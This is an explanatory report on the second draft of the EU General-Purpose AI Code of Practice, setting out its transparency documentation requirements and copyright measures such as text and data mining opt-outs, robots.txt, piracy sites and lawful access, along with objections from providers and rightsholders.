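# The second draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (December 2024): transparency and copyright

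## The law behind the draft and how it was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on the provider of such a model, meaning the company or body that puts it on the EU market. The Act states those duties in only a few lines, and the Code spells out what a provider can do to meet them. A provider that signs the Code is called a signatory.

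The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They produced three drafts for consultation and then a final version. The second draft, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, came out on 19 December 2024. Nineteen of its twenty-one Commitments concerned only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Commitment 1, on documentation, and Commitment 2, on copyright, applied to providers generally.

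### The duties in Article 53

Both Commitments rest on Article 53(1) of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text, and points (a) to (c) have not changed since the chairs quoted them in 2024. In plain words, a provider must:

- (a) keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and how it performed, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask for it;
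- (b) give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties under the Act;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the statements by which rightsholders forbid the mining of their works;
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

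Only point (d) requires the provider to disclose anything to the public. Regulators see the documentation under (a) on request, business customers receive the information under (b), and the provider does not have to publish the copyright policy under (c). According to a recital of the Act that the chairs cited, the copyright duty applies wherever the training takes place, so a provider that trains in the United States and sells in the EU also needs a policy.

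The draft covered points (a) to (c) but not (d). The AI Office chose to leave (d) out, even though Article 56 of the Act lists the level of detail of the training-data summary among the issues that codes of practice should cover. The AI Office wrote the template for the summary itself. Participants in the drafting could comment on its preliminary ideas until 31 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Authors and publishers who wanted the public to know what had gone into a model therefore had to make their case over a separate document with its own timetable.

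Providers of open-source models had fewer duties. Under Article 53(2), points (a) and (b) do not apply to a model whose provider releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and it never extends to the copyright policy or the training-data summary. The draft likewise exempted most open-source providers from Commitment 1 but applied Commitment 2 to all of them. The split is sensible because published weights let a downstream developer examine and run a model but don't show whether the provider copied the training data lawfully.

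A company that merely modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model was also meant to answer only for its modification.

### What a code of practice does

Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its duties until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write for the purpose. A code has less legal force than such a standard because signing it brings no presumption of conformity. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard has this presumption, so the law treats it as meeting the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Both the first and second drafts of the code warned in their preambles that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act".

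Signing the code mainly makes it easier for a provider to show the regulator that it complies. Providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, under the final Code the AI Office will primarily check whether signatories keep to what they signed, while other companies must show comprehensively how their models meet the EU's requirements.

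If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could set its own common rules, which would be binding rather than voluntary. So even providers that disliked parts of the draft had some reason to want a code.

A finished code needed official approval before it could do any of this. When the chairs wrote the draft, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether a code covered the duties in the Act. The Commission could also give it "general validity" across the EU, according to the older text of Article 56 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the procedure. In the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 56* sets out, the Commission assesses the code after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the provision on general validity was removed.

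### The text and data mining exception

Understanding point (c) requires some copyright law. Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission, and training a model involves copying on an enormous scale, because the provider has to download and store material before processing it. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, contains an exception that can make such copying lawful without permission. The exception covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data.

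The exception allows anyone to copy "lawfully accessible" works for TDM and to keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* describes it as permitting TDM "for all imaginable purposes", including commercial ones. IPPT's *Article 4* shows that rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" where the work is publicly available online. Lawyers call this opt-out a rights reservation. A separate exception for scientific research, in Article 3 of the Directive, has no opt-out.

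For example, suppose two news sites publish articles that anyone can read for free. The first has a machine-readable notice reserving its rights against TDM, and the second has no such notice. A provider's crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, visits both. The provider may copy the second site's articles for mining without asking or paying. Copying the first site's articles for mining without a licence infringes copyright, unless another exception applies.

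Rightsholders who say nothing are therefore treated as having given permission, so a great deal depends on what counts as opting out. A notice in a file that crawlers read clearly counts. A sentence in a site's terms and conditions is a harder case, because the words "such as" allow other methods of opting out without naming any. The chairs had to turn this open-ended phrase into instructions that an engineer could follow, and much of the argument over Commitment 2 was about how they did so, beginning with robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may not visit on a website. The exception also requires lawful access, so it does not cover copying by a crawler that breaks through a paywall, even if the publisher never opted out.

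The chairs left open whether every step of training a model counts as text and data mining (TDM). They made the relevant provisions conditional ("If Signatories engage in text and data mining") and stated that EU copyright law took precedence over the Code.

### From the first draft to the second

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the Code. It also ran a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants, including providers, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics, joined one or more of four working groups.

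Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. Its co-chairs were Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, and its vice-chairs were Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard. In practice, Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University in Frankfurt, led the copyright work with Castets-Renard, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa. Oliver and Bommasani, both computer scientists, handled transparency.

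The chairs released the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November. Participants had two weeks to respond through a survey, the European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They rated each provision on a four-point scale, from "close to where it needs to be" to removal, and could explain the rating and suggest improvements in up to 2,000 characters per answer. The survey also included questions for providers about which documentation items would be most burdensome and which they already published.

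The chairs received 354 written submissions on the whole first draft, covering all four working groups. They also held working group meetings in the week of 18 November and separate workshops for providers. The second draft appeared five weeks after the first and three weeks after the survey closed.

The next round gave participants little more time. They had until 15 January 2025 to comment in writing, a period that included the Christmas holidays. Working Group 1 met on 14 January to discuss transparency and on 17 January to discuss copyright, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The copyright meeting was two days after the written deadline, so participants could not use anything said there in their survey responses.

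### Commitments, Measures and KPIs

The chairs also reorganised the text. The first draft had Measures with Sub-Measures beneath them. Key performance indicators (KPIs) were supposed to form the lowest level, but the transparency and copyright part had none. The second draft had three levels. A Commitment was a general promise, a Measure was an action that carried it out, and a KPI was evidence that the signatory had taken the action.

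The copyright policy shows how Commitments, Measures and KPIs fitted together. In Commitment 2, signatories would promise to have a policy. Under Measure 2.1, they would write it, keep it up to date, apply it throughout a model's life and make someone responsible for it. The first KPI under that Measure was the existence of a single document setting out the policy and approved by the signatory.

The second draft replaced the five Measures and twelve Sub-Measures in the first draft's transparency and copyright part with two Commitments containing thirteen Measures. Eleven of those Measures and all sixteen KPIs concerned copyright.

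The idea of KPIs came from Article 56 of the Act, which envisages that codes will include them "as appropriate" and that the KPIs will reflect differences in participants' size and capacity. This helps to explain why several KPIs exempted small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The survey on the first draft had asked respondents to propose a KPI for every provision.

Gaps in the draft do not necessarily reflect deliberate choices. In their opening statement, the chairs called the draft a work in progress and its KPIs preliminary, and said some KPIs were missing for lack of time. They added that feedback they had taken up might not survive into the final Code, and that they might not yet have got to passages that had stayed the same. They also acknowledged that they had focused more on refining individual provisions than on making the parts fit together.

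### Why the wording changed

There is little public evidence of who caused which changes between the first and second drafts. The AI Office told respondents that it would keep their survey answers confidential, but some organisations published theirs. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, released its response to the first draft, and CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, lists its comments on all three drafts on its website. Organisations that publish their submissions may well differ from those that don't.

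Researchers have tried to get the rest. In December 2025, a researcher used AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions, to ask the Commission for material on the drafting, and later asked specifically for the feedback forms. The researcher was willing to leave out the contributions on transparency and copyright if the Commission needed to shorten the list.

The survey was only one way of influencing the text. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) cites a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access through meetings with the Commission and dedicated workshops. The Commission also had a great deal of influence. According to Goethe University, every published draft was first coordinated with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback.

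Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* contains no one-to-one meeting with a provider before 19 December 2024. The meetings with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft began in January and could only have affected later versions. The list does include a discussion on 27 November with two researchers about a paper on memorisation in language models. Three weeks later, the second draft contained a firmer provision against overfitting, which is training that fits a model so closely to its data that it may reproduce parts of them. The discussion may have contributed to this change, but so may survey responses or an official's comment, or the chairs may have planned it all along. Likewise, any other change in the second draft that matches somebody's known objection may reflect that person's influence, but the match does not establish it.

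The chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), about three weeks later than planned. The final Code followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

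## Transparency: what providers had to document, and for whom

Commitment 1 set out which records a provider had to keep about its model and who could see them. The first draft had one Measure for the authorities (the AI Office and national regulators) and another for downstream providers, even though both relied on the same table. The second draft merged them into Measure 1.1, under which signatories would draw up the information in Table 1, update it when the model changed, and supply it to downstream providers and, on request, to the authorities. The draft only encouraged signatories to consider making any of it public.

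Measure 1.1 also placed the disclosed information under the Act's protections for trade secrets and confidential information. The first draft's Measures had not mentioned these protections, which are directly relevant to the providers' objections to Table 1.

Under the new Measure 1.2, signatories would check their records for quality and integrity, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended alterations. The Measure encouraged signatories to follow established technical standards but named none, and it set no retention period. Its title included the word "security", but the text addressed only alterations, not theft or leaks.

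### Who would see what

Table 1 had 15 items. The official feedback survey numbered them, as COMMUNIA's *WG 1* (2025) shows; COMMUNIA is an association that campaigns for the public domain, and this was its response to the survey. Fourteen of the items came from Annexes XI and XII of the Act, which list the minimum information for authorities and downstream providers respectively. By recipient, the items divided as follows:

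- **Authorities and downstream providers (nine items):** the model's identity, its intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its release and distribution, its architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, its licence, the technical means of integrating it, and its training data. Some of the detail on architecture and training data was for authorities only.
- **Downstream providers only (two items):** how the model interacts with external hardware and software, and which software versions it needs.
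- **Authorities only (four items):** the design and training process, computing resources, energy consumption, and test results.

Most of this division makes sense. A company that builds a product on a model needs to know which file formats the model accepts, but not how much electricity its training used. It is strange, though, to leave test results out of the documentation for downstream providers, because they are an obvious way to show what a model can and cannot do.

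### From general descriptions to data points

The first draft's table mostly contained a sentence or two of general description per item, followed by an open question about how the Code should provide greater detail. The second draft broke the items into separate data points. The two versions differed most in these areas:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description and parameter counts; number and types of layers for authorities | General description and parameter counts; departures from standard architecture for authorities |
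| Web crawlers | Crawling mentioned as one way to acquire data | Each crawler's name, operator, collection dates and treatment of robots.txt |
| Human annotators | Annotation mentioned as one way to acquire data | Organisations managing the workers, with the workers' number and location |
| Synthetic data | Mentioned as one way to acquire data | Methods used and names of the AI models that generated it |
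| Filtering | Whether and how the provider filtered harmful or private data; how it detected unsuitable sources and bias | Separate descriptions for sexual abuse imagery, copyrighted works, personal data, bias, other harmful data and other legal concerns |
| Computing | Hardware, training time and number of operations, as examples | Hardware, days, hardware hours and operations for training; operations for a fixed task when running the model |
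| Energy | Hardware location, energy sources, consumption and emissions, as examples | Hardware owners and locations, energy mix, consumption in MWh, emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent (tCO2eq), and the method of estimation |
| Tests | Tests and results, or the fact that there were none | All tests and results |

The second draft was more specific, but it also dropped some requirements. Providers no longer had to supply web links to their current licence, acceptable use policy and distribution methods, state explicitly if they had done no testing, or give the number and types of a model's layers (the stages through which it processes its input).

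Providers may not have welcomed the replacement for the layer count. Any engineer on the project could look up the number of layers, but describing how the architecture departs from "standard model architecture practices" requires judging what is standard and documenting whatever the company has invented.

The second draft offered downstream providers less information than the first. Under the first, they would have learned what fraction of the data came from each source and whether the provider had filtered out harmful or private material. The second draft required more detail on both subjects but reserved it for authorities, so downstream providers would get only general descriptions of the data and its processing. A company building a medical chatbot might well want to know how the provider had handled personal data.

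An appendix listed ten essential elements of an acceptable use policy, the document that tells users what they may and may not do with a model. The elements ranged from a statement of purpose to the criteria for closing accounts. The list changed only slightly from the first draft, which had assumed that providers monitor how people use their models. The second draft required an explanation only from providers that do. It also removed a statement that signatories should share all the information downstream providers need to comply with the rules for their particular use.

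### An example: the training-data item

Suppose that a company called Fenmark has trained a text model called Larkspur. Both are invented. Its entry for training data might look like this:

| What Fenmark writes | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: web crawling, a licensed news archive, human-written examples, synthetic data and user data | Yes | Yes |
| Dates: crawl from March 2022 to June 2024; archive acquired in January 2024; user data collection continues | Yes | Yes |
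| Processing: removed duplicates and web page formatting | Yes | Yes |
| General description: mostly English and German text, with some computer code | Yes | Yes |
| Crawler: "FenBot", which Fenmark operated throughout the crawl and which checked robots.txt before each visit | Yes | No |
| Human-written examples: 400 workers in Portugal, managed by Tallis Data | Yes | No |
| Data acquired earlier: conversations from Fenmark's customer service product, used under its terms of service | Yes | No |
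| Synthetic data: mathematics problems generated by Fenmark's older model, Larch | Yes | No |
| Filtering: blocked known abuse sites and removed telephone numbers; no separate filter for copyrighted works | Yes | No |
| Size: 2 billion documents, of which 82% crawled, 8% synthetic, 6% licensed, 3% user data and 1% human-written | Yes | No |

A newspaper that suspects Fenmark of copying its articles would not receive any of these lines. The crawler's name would be especially useful, because crawlers normally give their name when they request a page, so the newspaper could search its server records for it. Even the authorities might not learn whether Fenmark had copied the newspaper's site, because Table 1 did not clearly require a list of sites.

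Fenmark's entry on filtering would also satisfy the draft. Signatories had to describe any methods they used to address copyrighted material in their data, but Table 1 did not require them to have such methods.

### The providers' objections

Some of the most specific objections to Table 1 are in the German parliament's lobby register. One position paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, does not name its author, but the register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024), lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the registrant. The company sent its papers on the draft to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

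A longer document, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, presents the shared views of several model providers without naming them. Google Germany GmbH registered it and sent it to the German digital ministry on 25 February, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024). Parts of its argument about documentation match Microsoft's paper almost word for word, so the two are better read as a coordinated position than as independent assessments.

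**Trade secrets.** Microsoft wanted to remove the description of departures from standard architecture and the information about each stage of training. Table 1 reserved both for the authorities, and Article 53(7) of the Act required those authorities to keep them confidential, so a competitor could learn about them only through a leak or a breach. That risk is real but much smaller than the phrase "disclosure of trade secrets" suggests, particularly as providers had to hand over the records only on request.

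The objection is stronger for parameter counts, because providers also had to give them to downstream providers, who could be numerous and might include competitors. The Act protects trade secrets here too, but the draft didn't say whether a provider could rely on that protection to withhold the count. The joint paper proposed size bands instead of exact counts. Bands would probably be enough for most downstream providers, but they are harder to justify for authorities, because the Act itself lists the number of parameters among the things a provider must document.

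The joint paper also proposed replacing test results with a "general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model". This conflicts with Article 53(1)(a), which expressly requires the results of the model's evaluation.

CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a statement the technology trade association issued the day the draft came out, made the trade secret argument in general terms. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said the draft "would jeopardise the trade secrets and confidential information of companies". The statement did not identify any item in Table 1 or discuss the confidentiality clause.

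One complaint was that providers had no agreed way to measure some of what the draft required. Table 1 specified units for energy and emissions but no method of calculation. Providers were to follow any measurement rules the Commission adopted later, but until then two companies could train identical models and report quite different figures. Table 1 also required the number of "data points" without defining whether a data point in text was a word, a page or a book.

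This is a good reason not to rank companies by their figures, but a weaker reason to withhold the figures, since the draft accepted energy estimates and required providers to describe how they had made them. The providers had a better case against the draft's scope, because the Act requires them to document only known or estimated energy consumption, while the draft added emissions and the owners and locations of the hardware. The joint paper warned that revealing the locations of data centres would create security risks. The country or region would usually be enough to check an emissions estimate, so an exact address seems unnecessary.

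Microsoft also opposed listing "restricted tasks" and the types of high-risk AI systems into which a company could integrate the model. The Act imposes extra requirements on high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. The lists were meant for downstream providers to read, so confidentiality is irrelevant here, but they could confuse those firms.

The complaint about restricted tasks is unconvincing, since providers already had to list forbidden uses in their acceptable use policies and the draft required the documents to be consistent. The high-risk list is more of a problem, because the provider of a general-purpose model can't foresee every product, and a customer might assume that an unlisted use is forbidden or that a listed one is approved. Stating that the list was not exhaustive would have dealt with much of this.

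### The rightsholders' opposite complaint

Rightsholders thought the draft required too little disclosure. *Intellectual property for all*, from the Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance for authors' rights, complained that the second draft showed no sign of having taken rightsholders' interests into account. Table 1 gave rightsholders no information directly, and adding more detail to it would not have changed that.

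COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), written from the perspective of users' rights, also argued that information in the copyright policy meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights is of little use to them unless providers publish it. COMMUNIA wanted the public summary of the policy to list all of a provider's crawlers, a detail that Table 1 reserved for authorities.

The second draft also dropped a record-keeping duty that mattered to rightsholders. Sub-Measure 5.4 of the first draft would have required signatories to keep records of their data sources and their authorisations to access and use protected content. The AI Office could have requested these records to check whether a provider had met its duty to have a copyright policy.

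Table 1 replaced only part of this. Providers had to list how they acquired data, including through licensing, and give the proportions from different methods and sources. They had to explain how they acquired the rights to data only when reusing data acquired earlier. A provider could report that 6% of its documents were licensed, without producing a licence or naming the licensor.

Even this partial replacement would not have applied to most open-source providers, because they were exempt from Commitment 1. Sub-Measure 5.4 had applied to them as part of the copyright rules.

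The Commission presented its proposed template for the public training-data summary on 17 January 2025, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template*. Later that month, a coalition of rightsholder organisations complained that the template would not let them assess whether a provider had trained on their content.

Providers objected to the same template because they thought it revealed too much. Google Germany's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* argued that detailed information about datasets would endanger trade secrets and that providers could not feasibly supply some of the required information, such as when they had collected the data for previous models. Satisfying both sides is difficult because a list precise enough for a publisher to find its own site also shows competitors where the provider got its data. The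 European Commission planned to adopt the template in the second quarter of 2025 but did not publish it until July.

### From Table 1 to the Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced Table 1 with a Model Documentation Form, where a provider could record everything in one place. It also increased the transparency Measures from two to three.

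The third draft kept much of the contested detail. In April 2025 Microsoft sent the German government *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper welcomed the closer alignment with the Act but still objected to documenting departures from standard architecture, the methods and models used to produce synthetic data, and the computing needed to run a model. The Form now required providers to give the unit as well as the number of data points, so a reader would know whether they were counting words or books. Microsoft wanted providers to be able to give ranges instead of figures accurate to two significant digits.

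The final Code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), kept the Form and strengthened its safeguards. National authorities' requests had to relate to the supervisory tasks they had at the time, such as checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. The Code also stated that anyone receiving information from the Form had to keep it confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. This addressed leaks, which Measure 1.2 had not covered.

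BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the better protection of trade secrets. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, noted in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* that the final version had more detail on how providers should describe the way they obtained and selected their data. The institute recommended machine-readable documentation so that regulators and others could compare models more easily. Rightsholders still had no right to see the Form, and the confidentiality rules prevented regulators from simply passing it on to them.

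## Copyright: how training data could be obtained

A provider can collect training data with its own crawler or take a dataset that somebody else has compiled. Measures 2.3 to 2.7 covered both. The European Commission's first draft had dealt with the same subjects, but the second often required a different degree of effort:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets (2.3) | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain assurances and test them, or else to examine samples |
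| Lawful access (2.4) | Ensure it | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it |
| Piracy websites (2.5) | Reasonable measures to exclude "pirated sources" | Reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude widely known piracy websites |
| robots.txt (2.6) | Use only crawlers that follow it | Use crawlers that follow it, as a minimum |
| Findability in search engines (2.6) | Take appropriate measures to protect it | Encouragement to protect it |
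| Other machine-readable opt-outs (2.7) | Best efforts | Best efforts, in proportion to size and capacity |
| Developing opt-out standards (2.7) | Join discussions if the Commission invites them | Encouragement to join voluntarily |

Suppose a software fault causes a company's crawler to bypass a paywall and copy 500 articles. If the company promised to "ensure" lawful access, it has broken its promise, but if it promised only "reasonable and proportionate efforts", it has kept its promise as long as it took sensible precautions for its size. "Best efforts" would normally demand more than reasonable ones, although neither draft defined these terms. Where the draft only "encouraged" something, the company could decline to do it and still comply.

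Whichever term applied, copyright law stayed the same, and the TDM exception would not cover the copying however careful Fenmark had been.

Rightsholders objected to the softer wording. On 27 January 2025, a coalition of creators and right holders (2025) wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, arguing that terms like "reasonable and proportionate efforts" had no basis in the legislation and would let providers avoid meaningful compliance. The 16 signatories were associations of newspaper, magazine, book and academic publishers, film and television producers, picture agencies, record companies, music publishers and collecting societies. One of them, GESAC, represents societies that manage the rights of more than 1.2 million authors and composers.

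### Datasets from third parties

The first draft required signatories to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a dataset. It encouraged them to ask how the supplier had handled opt-outs but gave little other detail.

Under Measure 2.3 of the European Commission's second draft, a signatory using a private dataset would seek assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the limits of any copyright exceptions, and then check whether those assurances were plausible. If it lacked sufficient assurances, a particular problem with public datasets, it would use the dataset's description and random samples to assess whether the compiler had collected the dataset lawfully, without having to check every work.

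The assurances also had to cover the exception for scientific research. This exception has no opt-out, but a company that trains a commercial model on works a university collected for research can't assume the exception covers its own copying.

The draft set no sample size, and small samples reliably find only large problems. If 5% of the files in a dataset came from piracy sites, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the share were 0.1%, the sample would include none about 90% of the time, even though a dataset of a billion files would contain a million of them. A file also seldom shows how whoever compiled the dataset obtained it, so sampling would achieve little without a good description of the sources.

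The coalition warned that "flimsy warranties by dataset compilers" could wrongly free providers from copyright liability, and that some compilers would be in countries where EU rules are hard to enforce. The concern about liability seems overstated because a supplier's assurance cannot make an infringing copy lawful, though it could help a provider satisfy the AI Office. The coalition also complained that the second draft had moved further from the Act's objectives, but Measure 2.3 required more checks than the first draft had.

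In *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, COMMUNIA had instead argued that the contract checks should not apply to datasets under free licences unless the provider had negotiated an individual contract. Without one, it said, the provider itself should have to identify and respect opt-outs. Sampling is easier because nobody has to look up the opt-out status of each work.

### Lawful access

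Measure 2.4 attracted some of the strongest opposition. According to COMMUNIA, at the working group's copyright meeting on 17 January 2025, many rightsholders, providers and civil society organisations questioned whether the measure was compatible with the copyright directive. They disagreed about which side it favoured.

The coalition thought Measure 2.4 weakened the law, because the directive makes lawful access a condition of the exception, while the draft required only efforts to achieve it. COMMUNIA thought the measure made the law stricter. The exception covers "lawfully accessible" works, and a provider can arguably meet that condition just by not using illegal means to reach them. Measure 2.4 would also have required active steps.

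Both objections have some force because the directive's condition concerns the work, while Measure 2.4 concerned the provider's conduct. A company that copied only freely available pages without thinking about access could satisfy the directive but break its commitment under the Code. Fenmark, with its faulty crawler, could keep that commitment but fail to meet the directive's condition.

COMMUNIA also argued that only the Court of Justice could define "lawfully accessible", so the Code should not add its own interpretation. News Media Europe's *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025), a statement from one of the coalition's members, likewise argued that courts should interpret terms such as "best efforts". It still called for the Code to set out a clear principle of observing lawful access.

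Providers wanted fewer obligations, and the paper that Microsoft registered with the German parliament, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, proposed deleting Measures 2.3 and 2.4. It argued that they reversed the burden of proof by making providers demonstrate compliance proactively, at considerable administrative cost. The cost was real, especially for companies with many data sources. But the Measures did not change who has to prove what in a copyright case, and the Act already required a policy for complying with copyright law. Such a policy probably could not work if the provider never checked where its data came from.

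Google's criticism in early 2025 concerned the second draft too. In February, its German subsidiary registered a joint paper by providers that was explicitly about that draft.

### Piracy websites

The first draft suggested that signatories could avoid pirated material by excluding the sites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. Measure 2.5 in the second draft dropped the list and narrowed the definition of a piracy site to one that is widely known, makes infringing content available on a commercial scale and has no substantial legitimate uses. The second draft also encouraged signatories to take account of exclusion lists from public authorities in the EU, the wider European Economic Area and their home countries.

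Dropping the Watch List was sensible. As COMMUNIA had pointed out, the Commission compiles it from stakeholders' reports without taking a position on their allegations. The list includes physical marketplaces, has no legal effect and does not establish that anyone has broken the law. A competitor's complaint could have put a company on providers' blocklists.

The new definition had gaps too. It would not cover a video platform full of pirated films if people also used the platform for their own videos, or a new copy of a notorious site until the copy became widely known. Measure 2.5 applied only to crawling, so a provider that downloaded a collection of pirated books through a file-sharing network would not have breached it, although the provider would have had trouble showing reasonable efforts under Measure 2.4.

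### robots.txt and other opt-outs

A newspaper that doesn't want an AI company to copy its site can add two lines to its robots.txt file, one naming the company's crawler and the other closing the site to it. Nothing technical stops a crawler from ignoring the file. Measure 2.6 would commit signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt instructions as specified by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft did not qualify this commitment by reference to efforts, proportionality or company size.

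robots.txt has serious limitations as a copyright tool. According to COMMUNIA, a publisher could not use it to rule out AI training by all crawlers while allowing other uses. The publisher had to name each training crawler, including any it had never heard of, or shut out every crawler, including those of search engines. Only whoever controls the website can edit the file, and often that isn't the rightsholder. The file is also of limited use for music and films, which rightsholders mostly distribute outside the open web.

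Some companies both train models and run search engines, and a publisher may decide not to block their training crawlers if it fears disappearing from their search results. The first draft required these companies to take appropriate measures to prevent such blocking from making content harder to find in their search engines. The second draft only encouraged them to do so, even though it cited a recital of the copyright directive under which opting out of text and data mining should not affect other uses.

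Measure 2.7 covered other machine-readable opt-outs, whether for a whole source or a single work. As in the first draft, signatories would make best efforts to identify and respect them "in accordance with widely used industry standards", but now in proportion to their size and capacities. Under the first draft, the Commission would also have convened and chaired meetings to develop new standards. Larger signatories had to attend in good faith if invited, and the Commission could then publish information on the solutions it expected providers to honour. The second draft no longer mentioned this role for the Commission and made participation in developing standards voluntary for all signatories.

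The coalition objected to the preference for robots.txt because neither the directive nor the AI Act limits how rightsholders can opt out. It wanted the next draft to either leave out robots.txt or state clearly that it was only one possible tool. The second draft already partly met this demand, since it called robots.txt a minimum and preserved the right to opt out in any appropriate manner. But the coalition was right that a rightsholder who used another method would get a weaker commitment.

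According to COMMUNIA, the chair defended treating robots.txt differently on the grounds that it was the only technical solution in large-scale use, and so the only one providers could fully commit to at the time. This is a good reason for treating robots.txt differently at first, but not for giving every later standard a lower status. COMMUNIA suggested that providers should commit fully to any standardised opt-out that emerged, and that the AI Office could keep an up-to-date list of them. Providers would then not have had to recognise every homemade notice on the web.

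### A song on someone else's website

Suppose a record company uses a song's metadata (the descriptive information stored in the audio file) to reserve its rights. A fan uploads the file to a music blog whose robots.txt allows all crawlers, and Fenmark's crawler finds it.

Measure 2.6 would not help the record company, which cannot edit the blog's robots.txt. Measure 2.5 would not help either, because the blog is not a widely known piracy site. It is less clear whether Measure 2.4 would help. Anyone can open the page, but the fan may have had no right to post the song, and the draft did not explain whether a song posted without permission is "lawfully accessible". Fenmark could argue that checking who owns every file on every blog goes beyond reasonable efforts.

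The outcome under the draft would therefore depend mainly on Measure 2.7. If record companies commonly used the same metadata format and Fenmark were a large company, best efforts would probably mean reading the notice and discarding the file before training. If the format were obscure or the company were tiny, Fenmark could probably use the song without breaking its commitment. If the blog's software had stripped the metadata, the file would contain no notice.

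The record company could still sue in each case, because the second draft did not change its rights under the directive. The first draft would probably have led to much the same result. It contained a general commitment to "identify and comply with" opt-outs, but it also required only best efforts for signals other than robots.txt.

### What became of the Measures

The chairs rewrote most of these provisions in the European Commission's third draft and again in the final text, Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*.

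| Second draft | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 Third-party datasets | Reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers that collected the data followed robots.txt | No separate Measure |
| 2.4 Lawful access | No circumvention of paywalls and similar technical barriers | Same commitment, with subscription barriers named |
| 2.5 Piracy websites | Reasonable efforts to exclude piracy domains that courts or authorities in the EU or EEA recognise as such | Exclude sites that those bodies recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale |
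| 2.6 robots.txt | Follow it and later versions of the standard | Follow it and later versions that the IETF shows to be workable |
| 2.7 Other opt-outs | Best efforts to respect cross-industry standards and generally agreed protocols | Respect formal standards and generally agreed protocols |

The final commitments were firmer but narrower. Providers no longer had to judge for themselves which sites were piracy sites, because they could rely on official findings, and under the Code a web page would link to the relevant lists. Providers were still encouraged, but not required, to protect findability in search engines.

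The third draft also limited the commitments on access and opt-outs to web crawling. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* welcomed the ban on circumvention but pointed out that Meta had downloaded large book datasets, including pirated books, through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. The new Measure on piracy domains would not have covered such downloads, although Measure 2.4 of the second draft would have, because it applied however the provider obtained the works.

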